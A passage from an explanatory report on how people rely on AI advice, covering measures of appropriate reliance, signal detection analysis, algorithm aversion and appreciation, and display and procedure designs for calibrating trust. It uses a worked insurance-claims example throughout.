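Her relative AI reliance is 35/50 = 0.70 and her relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40. She was right on 140 decisions (70%) before seeing the advice and 163 (81.5%) afterwards.

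Whether this is a good result depends on the standard. The system has helped her, but it is right on 170 of the 200 decisions (85%) by itself, so the company would have done better by accepting every recommendation. With perfect discrimination, she would have switched whenever the system was right and never when it was wrong, and 190 decisions (95%) would have been right. She could reach that upper limit only if the file or her own knowledge always showed whether she or the system was right.

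Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either alone. By that definition, the clerk's reliance isn't appropriate. But doing better together also depends on how much the person's judgement can add, which was almost nothing in the fake-review experiment that Guo and colleagues examined. The two rates are more useful than a pass or fail for judging the clerk herself.

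Researchers don't agree on what to count. Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance:

- The traditional view, in ten studies, compares only the final decision with the advice. Ending up with the same wrong answer as the AI counts as over-reliance, even if the person had that answer from the start.
- The appropriateness view, also in ten studies, is the one from Schemmer and colleagues.
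- The dominance view, in two studies, looks at whether the technology's influence on the decision was beneficial or detrimental. It also classifies cases where the person and the AI agreed at first. A clerk who correctly switches to the system's answer shows "beneficial over-reliance", which the other two views would count as a success.

These choices change the figures, so a rate of over-reliance means little unless the study states what it divided by. The clerk ends up with the system's wrong answer on 22 of the 30 claims the system gets wrong, so on the traditional view she over-relies 73% of the time. If we count only those she first got right, the rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. A formula listed by Raees and Papangelis divides the same 12 errors by all 70 initial disagreements, which gives 17%.

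The two-step protocol can also change the behaviour it measures. Making people commit to an answer before they see advice tends to reduce over-reliance, and some designers use it for that purpose. Clerks who normally see the recommendation as soon as they open a file may therefore rely on it more at work than in the test.

Reliance can also be estimated by comparing people who see the advice with people who don't. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for those of its ten datasets that have no decision from before the advice was shown. Suppose a system rightly recommends paying a claim. If 40 of 100 clerks refuse the claim without seeing the recommendation, and 30 of another 100 refuse it after seeing the recommendation, then the advice changed the decisions of an estimated 10 of the 40 who would otherwise have refused, or 25%. This method gives a rate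 for the group, but it can't show which clerks rely on the system too much.

### Telling good advice from bad

A clerk who accepts nearly all advice will have high relative AI reliance and low relative self-reliance, and one who rejects nearly all of it will have the reverse. Neither clerk has to be able to tell good advice from bad to get these scores. Signal detection theory separates this ability from a person's general willingness to accept advice.

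Berger and colleagues treat right advice as the signal. The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that people accept when they first disagreed with it. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that they accept. For yes-or-no decisions, H equals relative AI reliance and F equals 1 minus relative self-reliance. The theory combines them in two ways:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

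Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is zero if the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and rises as the person gets better at telling them apart. Response bias, c, is negative if the person tends to accept advice and positive if they tend to reject it. The formulas assume that people's impressions of right and wrong advice follow normal curves with the same spread.

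For the clerk, H is 0.70 and F is 0.60, so d′ is 0.27 and c is −0.39. She readily accepts advice but can barely tell whether it is right. The table shows how she would do on the same 200 decisions if either value changed.

| Clerk | d′ | c | Right advice accepted (of 50) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.27 | −0.39 | 35 | 8 | 81.5% |
| No leaning either way | 0.27 | 0 | 27.7 | 11.1 | 79.4% |
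| Accepts more readily | 0.27 | −1.5 | 47.5 | 1.7 | 84.6% |
| Discriminates better | 1.5 | −0.39 | 43.6 | 12.8 | 88.2% |

Warning her to be more sceptical would make her results worse. Accepting more advice would bring her closer to the system's 85%, but she can clearly outperform the system only by getting better at recognising its errors. Guo and colleagues similarly divide losses into reliance loss and discrimination loss.

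The same analysis changes the interpretation of the experiment that introduced the two relative measures. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. When the AI gave no explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people switched to right advice only 30% of the time (their relative AI reliance) and to wrong advice 28% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. They were reluctant to switch and showed almost no ability to tell right advice from wrong.

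In ten datasets analysed by Berger and colleagues, covering more than 41,000 decisions, people who disagreed with the AI accepted 34% of its correct advice and rejected 80% of its wrong advice. Treating these averages as if they came from one person gives a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.63, which means they were too reluctant to accept advice.

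The better remedy differed by task. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have improved a lot just by accepting more advice. When judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their bias was already close to neutral, so they needed to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

Signal detection also applies to checking a machine's work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes it for tests in which people correct AI-assisted work. The signal is an error. The hit rate (d in the checking rule above) is the share of errors a person corrects, and the false-alarm rate (f) is the share of correct statements they change.

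Such tests often contain only a few errors, and someone who catches all of them has a hit rate of 1, which makes z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so four hits out of four become 4.5/5, or 0.9.

The paper also gives the best threshold for making a correction. The person should change a statement only if the evidence is at least β times as likely for an error as for a correct statement, where

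β = (share correct / share wrong) × (what is at stake in a correct statement / what is at stake in an error)

The stakes in each case are the value of the right response plus the loss from the wrong one. If 95 statements in 100 are correct and the stakes are the same for correct and incorrect statements, β is 19. If the stakes are four times as high for incorrect statements, β falls to 4.75.

Over-reliance can have causes other than the one *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes, which is a threshold for accepting recommendations that is too lenient for the stakes. The clerk in the example accepts 12 of 20 wrong recommendations because she can't recognise them as wrong, and with a stricter threshold she would lose more right answers than she gained.

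### Applying the results to trained workers

Most of these measurements come from people with no training in the task. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, mostly recruited online. About half listed this as a limitation, and about a third used a simulated AI. Wischnewski and colleagues found a similar pattern in 96 papers on calibrating trust. Nearly all the online studies recruited from crowdsourcing panels, 29 of the laboratory studies recruited students, and only eight recruited experts. None of the studies was done in the field.

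An experienced clerk could get a different result even with the same relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Suppose she is right on 90% of 200 claims before seeing advice from the same system. On 15 claims she is wrong at first and the system is right, on 25 she is right at first and the system is wrong, on 155 both are right, and on 5 both are wrong. With the same rates as before, 0.70 and 0.40, she gains 10.5 right decisions and loses 15. Her accuracy falls from 90% to about 88%, whereas the less experienced clerk's rose from 70% to 81.5%.

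The rates themselves may also differ, but it is hard to predict how. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that skilled workers might be better at spotting bad advice. Berger and colleagues divided participants in five datasets, some covering dermatologists and endoscopists, by how well they did without AI. They found no systematic differences in discrimination or bias between the strongest and weakest performers, so people who are better at a task may not be better at judging advice about it.

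A company should therefore use the experiments as a guide to methods and measure the rates on its own staff and cases. Raees and Papangelis also point out that most studies cover a single session of tasks with fixed right answers. Clerks use a system for months, and any customer letters it drafts can be partly right. The company would first have to decide which errors matter, and then check whether clerks find them.

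Even for simple decisions, a reliable measurement requires many cases. The clerk's relative self-reliance of 0.40 is based on only 20 claims, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.61. If the system is right on 95% of claims, the clerk is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated, a study would need about 500 claims to get even 20 where she is right and the system is wrong.

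Researchers can get more such cases by choosing them deliberately. Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that their AI, normally 86% accurate, was wrong on half of them. A company could do the same with old claims in a training exercise. But clerks who notice so many errors may become less willing to accept advice than they are at work. The exercise would then be a better measure of how well they tell good recommendations from bad than of how often they accept advice on an ordinary day.

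## How workers use advice from AI

An insurance company that measures how its clerks use the claims system may find that they reject too much good advice, accept too much bad advice, or both. Years before today's AI systems, psychologists studied these tendencies in people who received advice from simple statistical models, and their two best-known results seem to contradict each other.

### Algorithm aversion

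*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a less accurate human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, where an algorithm is any formula that makes forecasts from data.

In the first experiment, people acted as business school admissions officers. They used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to estimate how real students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made estimates from the same data. One group first made 15 practice estimates and learned the right answers. A second group saw the model's estimates for 15 students, along with the right answers. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own estimates for ten more students or on the model's.

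People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own estimates. Three more experiments that varied what people saw had the same result. In two of these, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Most people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but they still chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform.

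Seeing their own errors affected people's confidence less than seeing the model's errors did. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. People's average confidence in their own estimates was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. People made their choice soon after the practice round, so the experiments don't show whether trust in the model would have recovered.

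### Algorithm appreciation

In the 2015 experiments, participants who had not seen any results either preferred the model or were about evenly split, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. Other researchers have nevertheless often cited those experiments as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore's own experiments tested how people respond to advice before seeing any errors.

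In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph. They then all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the rest read that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's earlier guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. The researchers found similar differences when people predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. They also asked 119 academics to predict the result on attraction, and on average the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

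People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, people learned that the algorithm drew on estimates from 314 people, while the human advice came from one of them. On average, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's a weight of 0.24. For the best accuracy, they should have adopted the algorithm's estimate completely (a weight of 1) and averaged their own estimate with the other person's (0.5), so they underused the algorithm's advice more than the person's.

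### Why both results can hold

One difference is whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes, and another is whether the alternative is their own judgement. Logg and colleagues used material from the 2015 experiments but asked people to choose before seeing any results. In that study, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own judgement.

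Seeing an algorithm's results can make people more willing to use it. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments published mainly between 2020 and 2026, cites a forecasting study by Filiz and colleagues in which experience and feedback reduced algorithm aversion, as people learned how well the algorithm did compared with them. Irlenbusch recommends giving users this kind of comparison. But many people in the 2015 experiments could make the same comparison and still rejected the model.

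The type of task also matters. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on friends than on recommender systems when choosing books, films and jokes. This need not conflict with their own result on songs, because those choices depend on personal taste, whereas a song's chart position has a right answer. In an experiment by Jung and Seiter, which Irlenbusch reviews, time pressure made people less confident in their own forecasts and more willing to use an algorithm's.

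Experts often rely less on advice than other people do, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. Logg and colleagues compared 301 people recruited online with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. The online group gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online group's. The accuracy comparison covers only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong.

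Blame can make people use AI less or more. In a study by Allen and Choudhury that Irlenbusch reviews, experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt more accountable for the results of accepting bad advice. But Hüholt and Szech found that people delegated moral choices to an AI more often than to another person, which let them shift responsibility. Feier and colleagues found that people who delegated a task were treated more leniently after a bad result if a machine had failed, but not if a person had. A clerk may therefore check every claim if her manager blames her for trusting the system, but hardly any if the manager accepts "the system recommended it" as an excuse.

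### Letting people adjust the output

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how high school students had ranked on a maths test. They told everyone that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

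A second test with the same task, on 816 people, showed that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference:

| Largest permitted adjustment | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 5 on average. All three groups that could adjust the predictions made smaller errors than the group that could not, because more people in those groups used the model.

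Allowing a few large changes worked less well. In a task on airline passengers, 77% of people chose the model when they could overrule it completely on 10 of 20 forecasts. As a group, they were no more accurate than people who had to either use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use the model at all.

An insurance company could apply this by letting clerks change a suggested payment by up to 5%. But being able to adjust an algorithm's output may make people more willing to use it whether or not it is accurate. The model in these experiments forecast better than the participants, so using it more improved their results. With a poor model, more people would adopt its forecasts and be unable to correct the large errors.

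### Reliance among professionals

Irlenbusch concludes that people reject useful AI in some settings and follow poor AI in others, depending on their information, incentives and responsibilities, so neither aversion nor appreciation describes them in general. For example, Dargnies and colleagues found that managers often refused to leave hiring decisions to a better algorithm because they overestimated their own ability as recruiters. Feedback on their own errors made them more willing to use the algorithm, but an explanation of how it weighed applicants' characteristics did not. By contrast, Chevrier and colleagues found that people followed bad advice more often when it came from an algorithm than from a person, and earned less as a result.

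Under-reliance on AI may be more common than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found this. In its own experiment on people and AI answering questions together, people missed 3.9% of opportunities to benefit from the AI, and the AI misled them on 1.7%. These figures depend partly on the AI's accuracy, because an AI that is usually right gives people more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

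Recruitment provides a clear case of under-reliance. In *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2024) registered an experiment that randomly assigned job applications from teachers in Ghana to be scored by evaluators alone, by evaluators with help from OpenAI's GPT-4, or by GPT-4 alone. They found that fully automated screening raised hiring success by 11 percentage points, or 73%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 26%. Giving evaluators GPT-4's help produced no improvement, because they consistently disregarded it. The evaluators thought GPT-4 could not identify which signs pointed to a good teacher.

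Doctors can also gain little from using an AI that does well by itself. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

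Radiologists in another experiment relied too much on wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

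| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct with right suggestions | Ratings correct with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The study compares good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how accurate the radiologists would have been alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that does include this baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The paper also notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, as it is for the insurance clerk, who needs twenty minutes to check a file.

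These effects may be weaker in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that tested whether specialists simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could barely tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This is evidence that the doctors did not just copy the chatbot, but the notes would also look alike if doctors ignored it or would have reached the same conclusions without it.

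In customer service, an AI tool can help most workers and harm the best ones. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied staff who answered customers' messages on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The company randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Staff could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. On average, the assistant made chats faster and improved customers' ratings, but had no significant effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

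Staff with low ratings before the experiment gained the most. Those in the top fifth got worse ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back. Staff often handled several chats at once, and top performers using the assistant spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. The tool may have hurt their results by disrupting a routine that worked, even if its advice was good. An earlier study of customer support by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 15% rise in productivity, also concentrated among less experienced and less skilled workers.

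### Reasons for refusing good advice

Some workers reject advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested whether workers use AI less when an evaluator can see how often they follow its advice. He hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise blurred images. They chose a category, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. He told them the AI was right 85% of the time. A personnel specialist would help decide who was invited back at double the pay.

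The specialist evaluating the workers saw only how accurate one group was, but also saw how often the other group had switched to the AI's answer. The first group switched on 30.5% of images, and 79.1% of their final answers were right. The second group switched on 26.2%, and 76.4% of their final answers were right. They were no better at choosing when to switch. Both groups did worse than the AI alone, so letting the specialist see how often workers switched added to an existing tendency to rely on the AI too little.

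The workers all knew that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be if they returned to do the same work with the same AI. Many still seem to have feared that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. They had some reason to worry, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking accurate colleagues.

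Professional autonomy is another motive. Irlenbusch cites work by Ivanova-Stenzel in which people underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were clearly better. This suggests that people are reluctant to give up control, whether to a human or an AI. In a related study, information about performance led people to rely more on AI but rarely removed their wish for personal control.

Professionals want to keep control partly because of liability. Irlenbusch argues that experts may reasonably resist AI if they must answer for mistakes made by a system they do not fully control. A hospital could address this by setting out in advance who is responsible when a doctor follows a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. Training doctors to trust the system more would not remove their risk of being held responsible.

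Employees' aims may also differ from their employer's. Irlenbusch reports that conflicts of interest kept some retail workers from following algorithmic advice and some managers overrode recommendations to pursue other goals. Pay can narrow this gap. Greiner and colleagues found that people relied more on algorithmic advice when they were paid for performance than when their pay was fixed. Under fixed pay, describing the algorithm as "human-augmented" also increased its use.

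There is less direct evidence on fear of losing one's job. In the 2015 experiments, people were more willing to bet on the model over another participant's forecasts than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that aversion might be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace, but a general preference for one's own judgement would also explain the result. Workers' representatives are concerned about replacement. Education Week (2026) reported that new teacher contracts in St. Paul, Minnesota, and Ithaca, New York, seek to limit the use of AI to replace or evaluate teachers. A teacher may accept an AI tool's suggestions for a lesson but still object to the school using AI to evaluate her.

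### Whether more trust leads to better work

For more trust to improve work, it has to make people rely on the machine more, and the extra reliance has to improve their results. The second step depends on who is right in the cases where people change their behaviour. Suppose workers follow the AI instead of their own judgement in an additional share s of cases. If the AI is right in a share a of those cases and the workers would have been right in a share h, then

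change in accuracy = s(a − h)

In Almog's experiment, workers switched to the AI's answer on 4.3 fewer images in every 100 and got 2.7 fewer right. On those 4.3 images, the AI's accuracy was therefore about 63 percentage points higher than the workers', and relying on it more would have helped them. When the radiologists received a wrong suggestion, following it could only do harm. This is also why a person working with an AI can do worse than the better of the two alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues found on average.

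The 2015 experiments are among the few that measured both steps. Seeing the model make mistakes reduced people's confidence in it. That loss of confidence partly explained why they rejected the model, and rejecting it cost them money. More trust would have improved forecasts in these experiments because the model forecast more accurately than the people did.

Most of the workplace experiments measured people's behaviour and performance, which doesn't show whether trust was the cause. The evidence Irlenbusch surveys is also mostly about behaviour, because he uses "trust" to mean reliance under uncertainty and limited control. Almog told both groups the same things about the AI, so there is little reason to think they trusted it differently, yet the group under observation relied on it less and did worse. Conversely, many software developers say in surveys that they use AI tools whose output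 they do not trust.

Other research examines attitudes but doesn't measure performance. In *Vertrauen in KI kalibrieren* ("Calibrating trust in AI"), Thomaschewski, Tausch and colleagues (2025) say that trust is vital for bringing AI into companies' operations, and that people must calibrate their trust to use AI appropriately. Their overview of what influences trust can help a company understand why its staff hesitate to use a system, but it can't show that more trust would improve the staff's work.

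Professionals can also misjudge how AI will affect performance. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which 70,000 job applicants were interviewed by human recruiters or an AI voice agent, or could choose between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Contrary to professional recruiters' forecasts, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and a 17% higher rate of staying for at least 30 days.

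## Designing displays and procedures that calibrate trust

If clerks accept the wrong recommendations, their company can change what the claims system shows them or the steps they take before deciding, or it can train them. Experiments on such changes have had mixed results. In a table of common interventions, Raees and Papangelis list two that help appropriate reliance, which are second opinions and designs that force people to engage with the task. They list no effect for displays of the AI's uncertainty, or for explanations that show similar examples or point to the features behind a prediction.

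The table is only a rough guide. Its entries for displayed uncertainty and cognitive forcing (making people think before they can accept advice) are each based on one experiment. Most of the harmful influences it lists, such as a difficult task, are circumstances rather than design choices.

### Stated confidence

Many AI systems can attach a confidence figure to each output, so people know which outputs to check. Suppose the claims system is 95% confident in its recommendations on 800 of 1,000 claims and 60% confident on the other 200. If both figures are accurate, 760 of the 800 recommendations and 120 of the 200 are right, or 88% overall. The clerk accepts the 800 high-confidence recommendations and decides the other 200 claims herself.

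Overall accuracy rises to 91% if she is right on 75% of the doubtful claims, but falls to 86% if she is right on only 50%, even though she knew exactly how reliable the system was. To do better than the system on these claims, she needs information it lacks, such as what a builder told her by phone, or a better way of judging the same file.

The figures also have to be accurate. Suppose the system is right on 85% of the claims it marks as 60%. If the clerk, who is right on 75% of those claims, takes them over, overall accuracy falls from 93% to 91%. The figures must vary between claims too. If the system marks every claim as 88% and is right on 88% of them, the clerk can't tell which ones to check.

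*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which seeing the AI's confidence did not improve people's decisions, because the cases where the AI had low confidence were also hard for people.

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues came closer to meeting both conditions, because the AI's confidence was fairly accurate and unaided raters did better than the AI when its confidence was low. But showing raters the AI's verdict and confidence did not clearly improve their accuracy. On sentences the AI had judged wrongly, they did worse than unaided raters.

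This was a hard test for the display because raters saw only sentences where the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, so the figure could do little to help them tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Still, the same figure had worked well for deciding which sentences to send to people. A company with a reliable confidence figure may gain more by using it to assign claims than by showing it to clerks.

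Other tests of displayed confidence have had more favourable results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people made more accurate decisions when they saw confidence levels, and *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a study by Tschandl and colleagues in which confidence scores improved medical diagnosis. Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated confidence affected whether people believed an AI was right, but the accuracy people observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers.

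A language model can also express confidence in words. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence (UC Irvine, 2025). *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes another experiment, in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not make people more accurate. Hedging can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often on the wrong ones.

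More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking it in a language model's answers. Marking individual tokens (words or word fragments) made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without helping them find its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking. Benk and Sokol cite a 2026 paper by Ojewale and colleagues on visual uncertainty cues in decisions made with language models. Its title, *More is not better*, suggests a similar conclusion and also describes trust calibration as fragile.

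Most of these experiments are short and have low stakes, but *Missing Pieces* (Chen et al., 2024) studied 51 gig drivers planning their own working hours over time. An AI tool recommended schedules and estimated the drivers' earnings, and the researchers varied how it presented the uncertainty in those estimates. The drivers' trust depended on both their first impressions of the tool's accuracy and their later experience. Trust rose when the tool presented uncertainty in a form they could use for planning. This rise doesn't show that their trust was better calibrated, because some drivers may have come to trust the tool more than its estimates deserved.

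### Explanations

Designers add explanations so that people can check the reasoning behind an output. The standard early test of this is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) by Bansal and colleagues, which included the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. Those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did no better than the others.

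An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and people may judge the reason by how it reads. In research reported by UC Irvine, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when those answers were no more accurate.

In a 2023 study using maze puzzles, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they would gain by checking. On this account, an explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easier. Three paragraphs on why a storm damage claim looks sound would take the clerk time to read, and she would still have to check the file. If the system instead marked the line on the repair bill that doesn't match the photograph, she could check that point in seconds. In the checking rule, this would lower c, the cost of a check, and probably raise d, the share of errors she catches.

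Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an explanation help. Their AI could show its search results, selected quotations, its reasoning about each claim, a verdict and a confidence figure. Each group of raters saw a different combination of these for the sentences where the AI's confidence was low.

Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had misjudged. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations gained less when the AI was right, but did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This was the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. The quotations gave raters material for their own judgement without suggesting an answer.

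Sources can mislead too. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are irrelevant or the model invented them, though their trust usually falls if they check the references and find them inaccurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one experiment in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers and another in which citations raised trust even though they only weakly supported the answers. The quotations in the fact-checking experiment were safer than ordinary citations because software guaranteed that each one appeared on the web page, though the page could still be wrong.

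People also need to be able to judge the evidence. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners who made charts with conversational AI, points out that the chart was both the output they had to check and the evidence for the AI's interpretation of the data. Beginners who could not spot a badly made chart had no other way to check the interpretation.

### Disclosure of known limits

A company can tell people in advance what its system does badly. Ventura and colleagues varied what people learned before using the skin cancer system. Some saw examples of confident predictions, some saw unconfident ones, and some saw one of each. Another group saw one of each and also received the warning about blurred or otherwise altered photographs.

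Confident and unconfident examples led to similar levels of trust. The warning changed ratings of individual predictions, but only slightly and inconsistently. On average, differences in what people had learned explained only about 3% more of the variance in the gap between their trust ratings and the system's performance.

This is unsurprising because a general warning doesn't identify the cases it applies to. Someone who knows that blurring can change a prediction still has to notice that a particular photograph is blurred. *AI, Take the Wheel* concludes from earlier research that explanations help more when they show where and why an AI might fail than when they describe its reasoning in general. A claims system could follow this by checking each photograph for blur and putting a warning only on the affected claims. Unlike a warning during training, this would show the clerk which predictions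 to trust less.

### Answering first and slowing down

Cognitive forcing is based on the idea that people often accept advice without thinking about it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forms of it with 199 people who made decisions about nutrition with an AI's help. Depending on the form, people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer to appear, or ask to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the AI's answer and an explanation.

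But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy demanding thinking, so a company might see the least improvement in clerks who already tend to accept whatever the system recommends.

Most experiments on appropriate reliance ask people for their own answer first, so the results mostly show what a display adds once people have thought about the question.

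At work, requiring an independent answer can also take more time than it is worth. If the clerk had to reach her own decision on every claim, the system would save her almost no time. The company could require an independent answer only on the types of claim where its clerks do better than the system, and on a random sample of the rest.

Designers have looked for less demanding ways to make people think. De Jong and colleagues (2025) showed people only part of an explanation, left them to complete the reasoning, and reported less over-reliance. But in another study, *Engaging with AI*, questions from the AI encouraged people to reflect and may have made their decisions less accurate. *Engaging with AI* suggests that this was probably due to the extra effort and closer scrutiny.

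### Second opinions

A second opinion from another AI system can show a clerk which claims need checking, because if the two systems disagree about a claim, at least one of them is wrong.

This helps less when the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims and the only choice is whether to pay. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 10 claims and disagree on about 180. The clerk would find about 90 of the main system's 100 errors by checking those 180. If the two systems share half their errors, they will disagree on only 100 claims, and she would find 50 of the errors. The other 50 would look safer than before because both systems agreed. Two systems that learned from the same past claims may well share many errors.

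Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested second opinions with people who judged movie reviews. When people always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but also when it was right. This happened whether the opinion came from another person or another AI. When people could choose whether to ask another person, over-reliance sometimes fell without a rise in under-reliance.

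Raees and Papangelis also count a study by Chiang and colleagues (2023) as evidence for second opinions, but in that study, groups relied on an AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. The participants were assessing the risk that defendants would reoffend. Consulting a colleague may therefore help little unless the colleague forms an opinion independently.

Jain and colleagues had their AI show raters one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. These raters were about as accurate as raters with no help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. The researchers thought the raters might have ignored the arguments. If so, the design avoided over-reliance but wasted the raters' time.

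### Training with feedback on errors

With experience, people could in principle learn when a system is likely to be wrong. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that trust became better calibrated over 15 cases, but participants did not find out which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from. Practice with feedback looked more promising in the analysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues, though the evidence was indirect.

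Showing people an AI's mistakes can also put them off using it, as it did in the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) designed a training exercise in which people looked for weaknesses in an AI system, hoping to help them rely on it more appropriately. Participants relied on it less instead, possibly because they had seen its faults so early. Raees and Papangelis list this kind of poor first impression among the harmful influences.

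Errors do not always have this effect on behaviour. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured their responses. In that study, by Klingbeil and colleagues, reliance fell less than reported trust did. A training course that lowers clerks' reported trust in the system may therefore barely change their decisions.

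Training can instead focus on the task itself. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the choice a person would probably have made. Afterwards, people who had seen these explanations made better decisions on their own than people who had seen ordinary ones. In a claims department, such training could raise d without any mention of trust.

The best display may change as people improve. Jain and colleagues found that in the later round of the fact-checking experiment, when the raters had more practice, showing them the AI's full output made them less accurate than showing them nothing.

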